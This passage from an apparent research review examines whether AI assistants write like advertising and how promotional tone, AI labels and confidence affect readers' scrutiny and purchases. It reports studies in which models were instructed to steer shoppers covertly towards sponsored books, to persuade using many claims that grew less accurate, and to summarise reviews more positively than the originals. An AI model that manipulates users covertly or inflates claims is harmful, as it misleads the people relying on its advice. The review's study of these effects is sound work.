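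The 59% starting rate is puzzling because Chang and colleagues also report that the original model usually gave balanced replies. The judge may have counted quite mild advocacy, and no human checked its decisions. The score also left out replies that argued against a claim, which could explain why controversial claims showed no increase. The results also come from only one small model and one set of persuasive examples. The jump for conspiracy theories is probably too large to be noise, but the four-point rise for harmful claims could easily be noise.

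The experiment makes it more plausible that training on persuasive text can make a model write persuasively about unrelated subjects. This fits the theory that assistants picked up their default tone from marketing copy, but doesn't confirm it, because the examples were arguments rather than advertisements and the experiment involved no preference training.

### Which overlaps are real?

The techniques that assistants demonstrably share with advertising are the gentler ones. The table covers only answers that no operator or user has asked to be persuasive:

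| Technique | Evidence in unprompted answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Puffery and praise | Found in encyclopaedia-style and academic writing, with little data on shopping | Documented |
| Favourable framing | Common in the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, though the labels are unreliable | Documented, frequency uncertain |
| One-sided selection | Some edits drop objections, but some models give both sides | Documented in some tasks |
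| Social proof | Individual examples | Occasional |
| Authority | Frequent use of evidence, much of it probably legitimate | Unclear |
| Intense language | Reward models favour confidence, but the direct counts come from models that were trying to persuade | Likely |
| Soft selling | A similar mood, with no agreed definition | Resemblance |
| Implied claims and curiosity gaps | Individual examples, with no reliable count | Resemblance |
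| Commands, time pressure and scarcity | Little sign of them, and time pressure was rare in the audit | Mostly absent |

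## Do readers check upbeat claims less carefully?

Suppose an assistant says a vacuum cleaner runs for 60 minutes, but the manufacturer's specification is 40. Two theories of persuasion lead to opposite predictions about whether readers would notice this mistake more often in a plain answer or a promotional one. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a pleasant tone can take the place of checking, so readers would miss the mistake more often in the promotional answer. Under the persuasion knowledge model, a sales tone makes people suspicious, so they would catch it more often there. Each theory applies only under certain conditions, one of which concerns who readers think is talking to them.

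### How a pleasant tone could replace scrutiny

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. Elaboration is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. People think harder about the arguments when the subject matters to them and they have enough time, knowledge and attention, and then tend to accept strong arguments and reject weak ones. Otherwise, they rely more on cues that take little effort to judge, such as whether the speaker is famous, likeable or confident.

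In 1983, Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann tested the model with advertisements for an invented disposable razor. They showed 160 students either strong or weak arguments for it, with either famous athletes or ordinary people as endorsers. Some students expected to choose a razor as a gift afterwards, so the advertisement mattered more to them. Argument quality influenced these students more than it did the others, and the endorsers' fame influenced them less.

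Enthusiasm could influence readers the way a famous endorser does. A hurried reader might accept "clearly a fantastic choice" as the verdict and never look up the running time. But the model doesn't predict this for everybody. A dog owner about to spend £180 has good reason to read the sentence about pet hair.

Even if the promotional answer persuaded more people, that wouldn't show that they had checked less. To measure scrutiny, researchers usually vary the strength of the arguments as well as the cue:

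scrutiny = rating after strong arguments − rating after weak arguments

People who think about the arguments should rate the product much higher when the arguments are good. These invented ratings out of 10 show two ways in which an upbeat tone could raise a product's appeal:

| Answer | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Upbeat, and readers think less | 6.9 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
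| Upbeat, and readers simply like it more | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Only the smaller difference of 1.4 is a sign of reduced scrutiny. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases if they measure only belief or liking, which is a problem with much of the research on puffery.

#### Mood, distraction and repetition

A cheerful answer might also reduce scrutiny by putting the reader in a good mood. In 1990, Herbert Bless and colleagues had students recall a happy or sad event and then listen to arguments for raising a student fee. Strong arguments persuaded the sad students more than weak arguments did. The happy students responded about equally to both, unless the researchers had told them to concentrate on the arguments.

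Research on mood only weakly supports the idea that an upbeat answer makes people careless. A word like "featherlight" is unlikely to cheer anyone up as much as a happy memory does, and a good mood can also make people more careful. Duane Wegener, Petty and Stephen Smith found in 1995 that happy people examined a message more closely if they expected it to be pleasant, perhaps because reading it would keep them happy.

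Evidence on distraction fits the theory better. An advertising professor writing in The Media Online (2026) describes three experiments with advertisements for eco-friendly products, in which half of the participants first scrolled through Instagram for 30 seconds. This mental load made people more open to advertisements that stated a conclusion, such as "The facts make it clear, we're the best!", than to ones that left them to draw their own. But a stated conclusion is easier to understand, so the scrolling may have made people less willing to work things out without making them less critical.

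People tend to rate a claim as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory-truth effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found this effect for advertising claims, but it disappeared when people focused on accuracy. A promotional answer that praises a product at the beginning and again at the end might therefore make the praise seem more true. But the finding suggests that people can resist the effect if they have a reason to think about whether a claim is true.

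#### When caring more doesn't help

In *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, Johar found that people who care about a purchase are less easily misled by some claims but more easily misled by others. Highly involved people were more likely to draw a false conclusion while reading an incomplete comparison, such as "lighter" without saying lighter than what, presumably because they thought about it enough to fill in the gap. When a claim had an inconspicuous qualification, only the less involved people missed it.

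In the promotional answer about the vacuum cleaner, a careful reader would probably notice the flat sentence about pet hair among the praise, but might also be more likely to take "featherlight" to mean that rival machines are heavier.

### How a sales tone could put readers on guard

The persuasion knowledge model, introduced by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright in 1994, holds that people learn from experience how advertisers and salespeople work and use this knowledge to cope with later attempts to persuade them. When readers recognise part of a message as a tactic, they wonder what the speaker wants. If an answer calls a vacuum cleaner "fantastic", for example, a reader who recognises the tactic takes the word as a sign that somebody wants to sell the vacuum cleaner, not as information about it. The reader may then ignore the praise, look for a hidden drawback or distrust the whole answer.

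To question an upbeat claim, a reader has to make some effort and see a motive behind it. In 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani published experiments in which people judged a salesperson as either a customer or an onlooker. When the salesperson's ulterior motive was obvious, both groups used what they knew about persuasion. When it was less obvious, the customers, who were busy with the conversation, thought the salesperson was more sincere than the onlookers did.

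The reader's knowledge of the product also matters. Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer tested this in *Puffery in advertisements* (2010). The University of Illinois article *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds* describes two of the advertisements they invented, one for a cleansing gel with "Sebopur Complex" and one for a beer that used the "European Pilsen Method". People who thought they knew less than the intended audience rated the products higher, because they assumed the terms meant something to experts. People who considered themselves well informed reacted badly and saw the terms as an attempt to trick them.

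In a magazine for professionals, however, the same kind of claim generally made an advertisement more effective, regardless of how knowledgeable readers thought they were. Readers seem to have assumed that advertisers wouldn't use meaningless terms with experts.

Xu and Wyer used "puffery" to mean obscure technical claims rather than vague praise like "a joy to use". Everyone understands such praise, so readers are unlikely to think it is over their heads. The results apply more directly to an assistant that fills its recommendation with impressive specifications. People often ask an assistant because they know little about a subject, and the technical claims impressed people who knew little.

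Readers can also catch more mistakes by being more suspicious, without checking more carefully. Someone who distrusts everything in the promotional answer will doubt both the false running time and the correct weight, so they are no better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Do people believe puffery?

The law assumes that no reasonable person relies on puffery. In 1980, Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll tested whether people believe it, using claims from nationally distributed commercials. On average, people believed 39.6% of the puffery. Sixty-nine percent believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice". On average, people believed only 11% of the facts that the puffery implied. In further research published in 1981, Rotfeld and Rotzoll found that people believed puffery such as "makes hair look terrific" about as often as factual claims such as "helps control dandruff".

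These results are good evidence that many people take puffery seriously, but not that they fail to check it. The shampoo may well lather nicely, and some participants had probably used it. Believing a vague claim is a mistake only if the claim is wrong, which is hard to establish when the claim is vague.

Strong praise seems about as believable as mild praise. In 2002, Perry Haan and Cal Berkey compared several grades of puffery, from calling a product good to calling it the best. At each grade, 39% to 41% of people found the claim believable and 27% to 34% found it unbelievable. People's experience with the product best predicted whether they believed the claim. If the same applies to assistants, replacing "the best" with "very good" would make little difference to whether readers believe the answer.

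Recognising an exaggeration may not cancel its effect. In experiments that Elizabeth Cowley published in 2006, people judged exaggerated claims less credible than factual ones, but still rated the brand higher after seeing the exaggerated ones. Cowley's explanation is that people briefly accept a claim in order to understand it, and by the time they reject it, it has already affected what they remember about the brand. This is a problem for the persuasion knowledge model, because it means that readers can recognise exaggerated praise and still think better of the product.

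A claim can even change how people interpret their own experience. In 1978, Jerry Olson and Philip Dover served people deliberately bitter coffee. Those who had seen a claim that it had "no bitterness" were more likely to believe, after drinking it, that it wasn't bitter. However, "no bitterness" was a false factual claim, not vague praise, so the result is stronger evidence about the danger of factual errors than of an upbeat tone.

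Other experiments suggest that people do hold exaggeration against a seller once they have tried the product. In 1980, Bruce Vanden Bergh and Leonard Reid showed people different advertisements for a ballpoint pen and then gave them the pen. People's opinion of the advertiser and their interest in buying from it fell further when the advertisement had oversold the pen than when it had been accurate.

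Michael Kamins and Lawrence Marks reported a more mixed result in 1987. People found advertisements more truthful when they exaggerated a product's important qualities but admitted weaknesses in less important ones. Moderate exaggeration didn't reduce trust in the manufacturer, but people were unhappy after using a product that the advertisement had praised in extreme terms. Someone who buys pens every month can learn from this disappointment to ignore the praise, but the lesson is much less useful to someone who buys a vacuum cleaner once every ten years.

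#### A test with the answer in plain sight

Most of these experiments asked people for their opinions, so it is hard to say who was wrong. In *An experiment for regulatory policy on broadband speed advertising*, Timmons, McElvaney and Lunn (2019) gave 367 broadband customers in Ireland a task in which some choices were clearly mistakes. The customers saw four offers from invented companies, two with a speed of 24 megabits per second and two with a speed of 100. In each pair, the more expensive offer had a technical-sounding but empty label, such as "Lightning Fast", and the cheaper one had ordinary puffery, such as "Great Value". The offers stated their speeds, so anyone who compared them could see that the more expensive one was no faster.

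Even so, 21% of the participants chose one of the more expensive offers. This looks like a failure to check, but the labels may not have caused all of it. Every offer had a label, so there is no way to tell how many people would have made the same mistake without puffery. Two of the four offers were bad deals, so the result would also have been 21% if 42% of people had clicked at random and the rest had chosen carefully.

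The next task did include a comparison without puffery. Participants chose among four packages that rose in speed and price, and the fastest one had a technical-sounding label, an ordinary marketing label or no label. The technical-sounding label raised the odds of choosing a faster package by about 60% among people who had earlier chosen a fast offer, but cut them by about 70% among those who had chosen a slow one. The label seems to have attracted the first group and put off the second, so an average across all participants would have hidden both reactions.

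The evidence for this way of reconciling the two theories is weak. Timmons and colleagues hadn't predicted the pattern, and only about 95 people had chosen a slow offer, or roughly 30 for each version of the label. People who wanted cheap broadband may also have taken "Lightning Fast" to mean the package was more than they needed, without suspecting a sales trick.

### What changes when the speaker is an assistant?

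A shopper can guess why a salesperson is enthusiastic, but an assistant with nothing to sell gives readers less reason to look for a motive. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in which Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages opposing their own position when told that the messages came from AI. Participants thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. Such beliefs would keep readers from using their persuasion knowledge.

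The same beliefs could leave readers unprepared when an assistant does have a sales motive. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most shoppers didn't notice that the models were steering them towards sponsored books.

A conversational format may also make exaggerated claims more persuasive. *Beauty is truth* (2018) reports two studies of retailers' websites, in which inflated product claims led people to rate the sites more highly, especially when the sites were more interactive. The researchers argue that people treat interactivity as a sign that they can trust the retailer. An assistant is far more interactive than a retailer's website was in 2018, but the two are different enough that the findings may not apply to assistants. A rating of a website also doesn't show whether anyone checked the claims.

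#### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on scrutiny. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, everyone was talking to a language model instructed to argue against their original view. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

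Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was more or less fixed in advance. When a person disagrees with us, we often want to change their mind, so we come up with objections. People were less motivated to change an AI's mind, so they came up with fewer objections and became more open to the other view.

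This is strong evidence that the label "AI" can reduce one kind of resistance, because the same model wrote the replies for both groups. It doesn't show that an upbeat tone has the same effect, since the studies varied who people thought was speaking, not how enthusiastic the replies were. Arguing about when to exercise is also different from checking a fact. Somebody could accept an assistant's view on morning exercise without arguing and still look up the price of a vacuum cleaner. People who ask which vacuum cleaner to buy often have no position to defend, so there is less resistance to reduce.

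Other studies of the label's effect have had mixed results. According to FBK Magazine, people in a debating experiment were more inclined to agree or change their minds when they believed their opponent was an AI. The researchers weren't sure whether this belief made people agree or whether agreeing made them guess that their opponent was an AI. Tomaino's studies avoid this problem because the researchers decided what to tell each participant.

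PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used slightly simpler and less varied language, which could mean they put less effort into their replies, but this made no clear difference to the outcome. The difference in topic may explain the disagreement with Tomaino. There is plenty of evidence to discuss about a conspiracy theory, and good evidence should persuade people whoever presents it. The best time to exercise is closer to a matter of taste, so people's impression of the speaker may matter more. If so, labelling an answer as AI would affect how readers judge "a joy to use" more than how they judge a claim about battery life.

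It's also unclear how much conversation adds to persuasion. In the large British study that Simon describes, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had people interact with an AI to make them think harder about political arguments, but found no evidence that this persuaded them much more than one generic message did. Readers can object during a conversation, but the assistant can then answer the objection.

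### Does confidence hide mistakes?

The direct evidence on how promotional tone affects readers' mistakes is about confidence. In 2024, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. They seem to have improved because they relied less on the AI's wrong answers, though they still relied on some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

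This is good evidence that a confident tone makes some mistakes harder to catch. Together with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise hedges, it suggests one way training could make readers more likely to accept wrong answers. But it isn't evidence that confidence makes people think less. A hedge is a sign that an answer may be wrong, so people who respond to it are using relevant information. A promotional phrase such as "a joy to use" contains no such information, and removing it might not help readers notice mistakes.

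Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Added praise often makes a promotional answer longer than a plain one, so an experiment on tone would need to control for length.

Readers who become suspicious of a claim may still check it in the wrong place, by asking the assistant itself. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model's suggestions on a business case. As they challenged it more, its replies defended the original answer more strongly. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore produce another promotional answer, so it's safer to check a claim such as a product's running time on the manufacturer's website.

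### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments asked people to find the same mistake in an enthusiastic answer and a plain one. Researchers could test this by writing a plain and a promotional answer about each of several dozen products, with the same facts and the same planted errors in both. Both answers might give a running time of 60 minutes, for instance, when a specification sheet one click away lists 40. The two versions would be equally long, and each reader would see only one of them for each product.

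The researchers should first ask readers to write a short recommendation for a friend, and record whether the readers open the specification sheet and whether they repeat the false figure. After that, the researchers should ask them to mark each claim as true or false and say how sure they are. They should not begin by telling readers to look for errors, because Bell and colleagues' results suggest that a focus on accuracy can remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

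Counting the errors that people catch isn't enough, because a reader who marks every claim as false will catch them all. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, also takes account of false alarms, which in this case are true claims that readers mark as false:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of true claims marked as false)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ (pronounced "d prime") means that readers are better at telling true claims from false ones. Here are some invented results:

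| Answer | Errors caught | True claims marked as false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Promotional, with less discerning readers | 45% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Promotional, with more trusting readers | 45% | 10% | 1.16 |
| Promotional, with more suspicious readers | 75% | 34% | 1.09 |

The less discerning readers and the more trusting ones catch equally few errors, but for different reasons. The less discerning readers have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict for people who are paying little attention. The more trusting readers can still do this as well as before, but they need stronger evidence before they call a claim false, so a warning might be enough to help them. The suspicious readers fit the persuasion knowledge model. They catch more errors but also reject more true claims.

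The readers' confidence would show how well calibrated they are, meaning how closely their confidence matches their accuracy:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of judgements that are correct

A reader who is 85% sure on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. An upbeat tone might increase overconfidence without changing d′, the measure of how well readers tell true claims from false ones. This would matter outside the laboratory because people who feel sure have little reason to check the specification sheet.

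To test whether the speaker matters, the researchers could tell half of the readers that the text came from an AI assistant and the other half that it came from a shop. If persuasion knowledge depends on a visible motive, the promotional tone should make readers more suspicious of the shop than of the assistant. The researchers could also write a further set of answers that leave out a drawback, such as the pet hair, to see whether readers ask about it. They should analyse this set separately because it tests one-sided selection, not wording.

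The experiment would have to be large. Suppose readers catch 60% of the errors in plain answers and 50% in promotional ones. If each reader judged a single error, the researchers would need nearly 400 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a drop from 60% to 55%, they would need about 1,500. Planting several errors per reader would reduce these numbers, but not proportionally, because a careless reader tends to miss more than one. A study with 50 readers per version that found no difference would be very weak evidence that the tone is harmless.

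## Does the tone change what people choose?

Someone who misses an error in a promotional answer may still buy the right product, so the effect on choices has to be tested separately. Ideally, researchers would give people plain and promotional answers with the same facts and record what they bought. The closest experiments so far either changed the facts along with the wording or told a model to sell something.

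### Summaries that turn reviews positive

Shopping and travel sites use language models to summarise customers' reviews, which doesn't require the model to sell anything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested how often such summaries change a text's tone and whether the change affects people's decisions to buy. They had models summarise 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change of framing if the two labels differed.

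Averaged over all the models, 26.4% of the summaries changed the framing. That sounds like a promotional habit, but the changes went in both directions. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the team broke down the changes for four models. Adding up its figures gives these shares of all the Amazon summaries:

| Model | More positive than the review | Less positive than the review | Positive when the review wasn't |
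|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

These small, old models mostly made reviews more neutral rather than more promotional. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

Some of the changes may come from the labelling rather than the summaries. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' own star ratings on 92% of a test set of 500 reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its mistakes on a review and on the summary are unrelated, about 15% of pairs would seem to change even if every summary were faithful. That is roughly the total for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models. The mistakes are probably related, since both texts describe the same product, so the share of false changes should be lower. But many reviews mix praise and complaints, and giving each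 one a single label is bound to produce some arbitrary changes.

#### The purchase experiment

A reviewer of the paper objected that the team had not tested whether these changes affect people's decisions, so the team added an experiment. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says that 70 people read either original reviews or models' summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after an original review. In their reply to the reviewer, Alessa and colleagues say the summaries also raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%.

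The gap is too large to dismiss as chance. The published test statistic implies about 700 decisions, or ten per person. The test wrongly treats them all as independent, but even if each person read only one kind of text and their ten answers counted as one, the gap would still be nearly three times its standard error.

The paper's abstract says that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary instead of the original review. The gap is about 31 percentage points, which makes a purchase 60% more likely. A more serious problem is that the experiment used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. Those made up about 4% of all summaries from the four models above.

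If 4% of summaries raise purchases by 31 points and the rest have no effect, the average increase is about 1.2 points. Summaries that tone down a positive review presumably reduce purchases, so the average summary might not increase them. The risk is greater for someone considering a bad product, because only neutral and negative reviews can become wrongly positive.

#### Was it the wording or the omissions?

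The summaries differed from the reviews in wording, content and length, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The Amazon reviews averaged about 2,200 tokens (word fragments), or well over a thousand words, so any summary had to leave out most of the review. Even an accurate summary might have persuaded more readers to buy a headlamp than a long, rambling complaint would. Alessa and colleagues could have checked this by giving a third group accurate summaries of the same reviews.

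Some evidence suggests that the models left out more from some parts of a review than others. Alessa and colleagues split each review into thirds and measured how closely the summary resembled each one. On average, the summaries were closest to the first third. If a customer begins with praise and ends with the fault that made them return the product, such a summary could easily omit the fault. However, the average differences were small (0.85 against 0.83 for GPT-3.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning), and people often put their overall verdict first.

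The experiment supports the fairly modest conclusion that when a summary gets a review's verdict wrong, people who can't see the review tend to believe the summary, at least when no money is at stake. This is a problem of accuracy, and it would remain even if the summary's tone were neutral.

#### Hotel summaries

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews, using VADER, a word-based tool that scores sentiment from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with poor ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

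The measure probably exaggerates the gap, because a summary of many reviews can score higher than their average without leaving out the complaints. Suppose nine hotel reviews score 0.95 each and a tenth, from a furious guest, scores −0.9. Their average is 0.77. A fair summary would be mostly positive with one sentence about the complaint. It could easily score 0.94, since VADER adds up the scores of the words in a text and then scales the total to between −1 and 1.

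The pattern across hotels is harder to explain away, though it arises partly because a hotel whose reviews already score 0.9, near the top of the scale, has little room for inflation. TripAdvisor may also have prompted its model to use a particular tone. Quan and Shen studied what travellers read but didn't measure bookings, so their results don't show whether the tone affected where people stayed.

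### A bookshop with a hidden sales target

Salvi and colleagues measured choices. In January and February 2026, their participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books costing between $2.99 and $10 and picked one to receive. (Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid participants the price of the book instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.) Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which looked up five matching books at a time. In each set of five books, one picked at random was sponsored.

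There were five versions of the shop:

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Model had orders to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
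| Chat, covert persuasion | Model had orders to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A shopper choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Showing sponsored books first in a chat raised that by a few percentage points, and the difference between chat and search could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34 points. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two chat groups, which used the same interface, so the extra sales must come from what the models wrote. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

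This is the best evidence that an assistant's words can change what people choose. But this choice was easy to change. The sponsored book was always among the five closest matches to the shopper's request, so switching usually meant taking one suitable book over another, and it cost the shopper nothing. It should be harder to persuade a dog owner to spend £180 on a vacuum cleaner that leaves pet hair in the carpet, but the experiment didn't measure how much harder.

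#### Labels and detection

The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points. Salvi and colleagues report that this reduction isn't statistically significant, but their range for the true effect runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the result doesn't prove that labels don't work. The labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, in a second study, so shoppers weren't randomly assigned between the two. Still, more than half of the warned shoppers chose a sponsored book, and even a 15-point reduction would have left the rate far above the 27% for placement alone.

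The researchers asked people whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which. A person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no favouritism. In the unlabelled persuasion version, only 22.3% of people noticed any, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named. The low rate of noticing fits the persuasion knowledge model, since nothing had made shoppers look for a motive.

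The score of 35.1% in the labelled version is surprisingly low, since the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice. Someone could reasonably think both that a book was sponsored and that the chatbot had described it fairly. If some people thought this, the score understates how many knew about the sponsorship.

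#### Did the shoppers regret it?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had truly convinced people, because those who had been steered valued their books as much as those who hadn't.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, but in every version most people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. Because so few people valued their choice, the test isn't a sensitive measure of whether persuasion led them to the wrong book. The result is still evidence against the idea that shoppers picked sponsored books just to humour the chatbot.

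The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In each of the persuasion versions, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the fewer than 40% who had kept it at first. But the share also fell by 3.2 points in the chat version that only placed books first, with no attempt at persuasion. Much of the drop may therefore be a reaction to learning that the shop had a hidden purpose, regardless of what the chatbot had written. Among people who had used the search page, the drop was 1.2 points and could be due to chance.

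### Which techniques went with sales?

The random assignment shows that the persuasive models sold more sponsored books, but not which of their techniques did it. To look into this, Salvi and colleagues had three language models label every book description for eleven techniques, and counted a technique only when all three agreed. For each conversation, they calculated how unevenly the model had used each technique:

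Δ = share of sponsored books described this way − share of other books described this way

For techniques that run a book down, such as adding caveats, they reversed the sign, so that a higher Δ always meant better treatment for the sponsored books. They then fitted a regression to the 1,207 conversations in which a model was trying to persuade:

chance of choosing a sponsored book = baseline + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

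The baseline depends on the model and the version of the shop. Each β is the difference in sales between a conversation that used the technique completely one-sidedly and one that used it evenly, with the other techniques held constant:

| Technique | β, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats about the other books | 20.9 | 10.9 to 31.0 |
| Flat descriptions of the other books | 18.9 | 7.7 to 30.0 |
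| Linking the sponsored book to the shopper's tastes | 11.8 | 3.8 to 19.8 |
| Superlatives and emotional praise | No clear association | |

If the association between caveats and sales is causal, the openly persuasive models' 55-point gap in caveats between rival and sponsored books would account for about 11 extra points of sales (0.55 × 20.9).

The bookshop data don't show that gushing is harmless, even though empty rhetoric also made no clear difference to the simulated customers in *Machine Bullshit*. In the openly persuasive version, nearly every sponsored book got superlatives and almost no other book did. A regression estimates a technique's effect by comparing conversations that used it with conversations that didn't, and here hardly any conversations went without superlatives. If superlatives had added 20 points to sales in every conversation, the regression would have counted most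 of those 20 points in the baseline and shown no effect of praise. Salvi and colleagues give a similar explanation.

#### Why these are associations

The researchers chose at random which shoppers would talk to a persuasive model, but the models' use of each technique depended on what the shopper wrote. For example, a reader might say they are tired of long fantasy novels. If the sponsored book is a short thriller and the other four are long fantasies, the model will probably add caveats about the length of the other four, and the reader will pick the thriller. The regression attributes that choice to the caveats, although the reader would have picked the thriller anyway and the caveats were good advice.

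A shopper's preference can also affect the tone. Someone who shows early interest in the sponsored book may get a long, personal description of it and only a line about each of the others. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that features of the conversation could have encouraged both the techniques and the sale.

The same problem affects the researchers' explanation of why covert persuasion sold less. The gap between open and covert persuasion shrank from 20.5 points to 8.8 when they adjusted for the eleven techniques, and to 1.7 when they also adjusted for linguistic measures from LIWC, the word-counting program. Length was the most important of these measures. Openly persuasive models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, while covertly persuasive models wrote only 29 more.

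The extra length is hard to classify as wording or selection, because sixty-seven more words can include a lot of praise but also the plot, the setting and the prizes the book has won. Caveats are also hard to classify, because a model can invent a reason for doubt, phrase a fair point gloomily, or mention a real drawback of one book and omit the same drawback of another. Most of this looks closer to one-sided selection than to promotional wording, but that judgement depends on how the two are defined, and the experiment didn't measure it.

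A better test would assign the techniques at random. One group of models could praise the sponsored book lavishly but give the same number of facts and caveats for every book. Another could describe all the books in the same flat tone but mention drawbacks only for the rivals. Comparing each group's sales of the sponsored book with those of an even-handed model would show how much each technique affects sales.

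### Persuading with facts

Research on politics suggests that the amount of information matters a great deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the British experiments that Simon summarises, which had 76,977 participants in total. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

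A model simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Storytelling and other psychological strategies were less persuasive, and two of them, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than no strategy. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

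Claims didn't have to be accurate to persuade people. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The models apparently kept making claims after they ran short of good evidence. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to make up information made more of its claims inaccurate but didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

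Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the strategies at random, so the fact-heavy strategy's advantage is a causal effect. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is weaker evidence of cause, because a model that focuses on facts may also sound more serious, write longer messages or use better arguments.

#### Do boosters explain it?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing promotional wording. It compared the persuasiveness of models with that of ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in 18,978 written conversations. The models were more persuasive than every human group, and they moved people's political attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

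The models used fewer boosters, maximisers and hedges than the people did, and adjusting for all three didn't reduce the models' advantage. This contradicts the earlier quiz experiment, in which the models' maximisers seemed to explain part of their success. The models in the newer study were more persuasive without sounding more emphatic, so emphatic language can't be necessary for AI persuasion. It might still help, but nobody tested this by giving two groups the same facts with and without the boosters.

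Models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced a model to write at the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over debaters who had been coached for a rematch. Readers said they learned less from the restricted model and found its arguments weaker. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the facts, but tone seems an unlikely explanation.

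People were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). This suggests that a long list of confident specifications could be riskier for shoppers than praise like "a joy to use".

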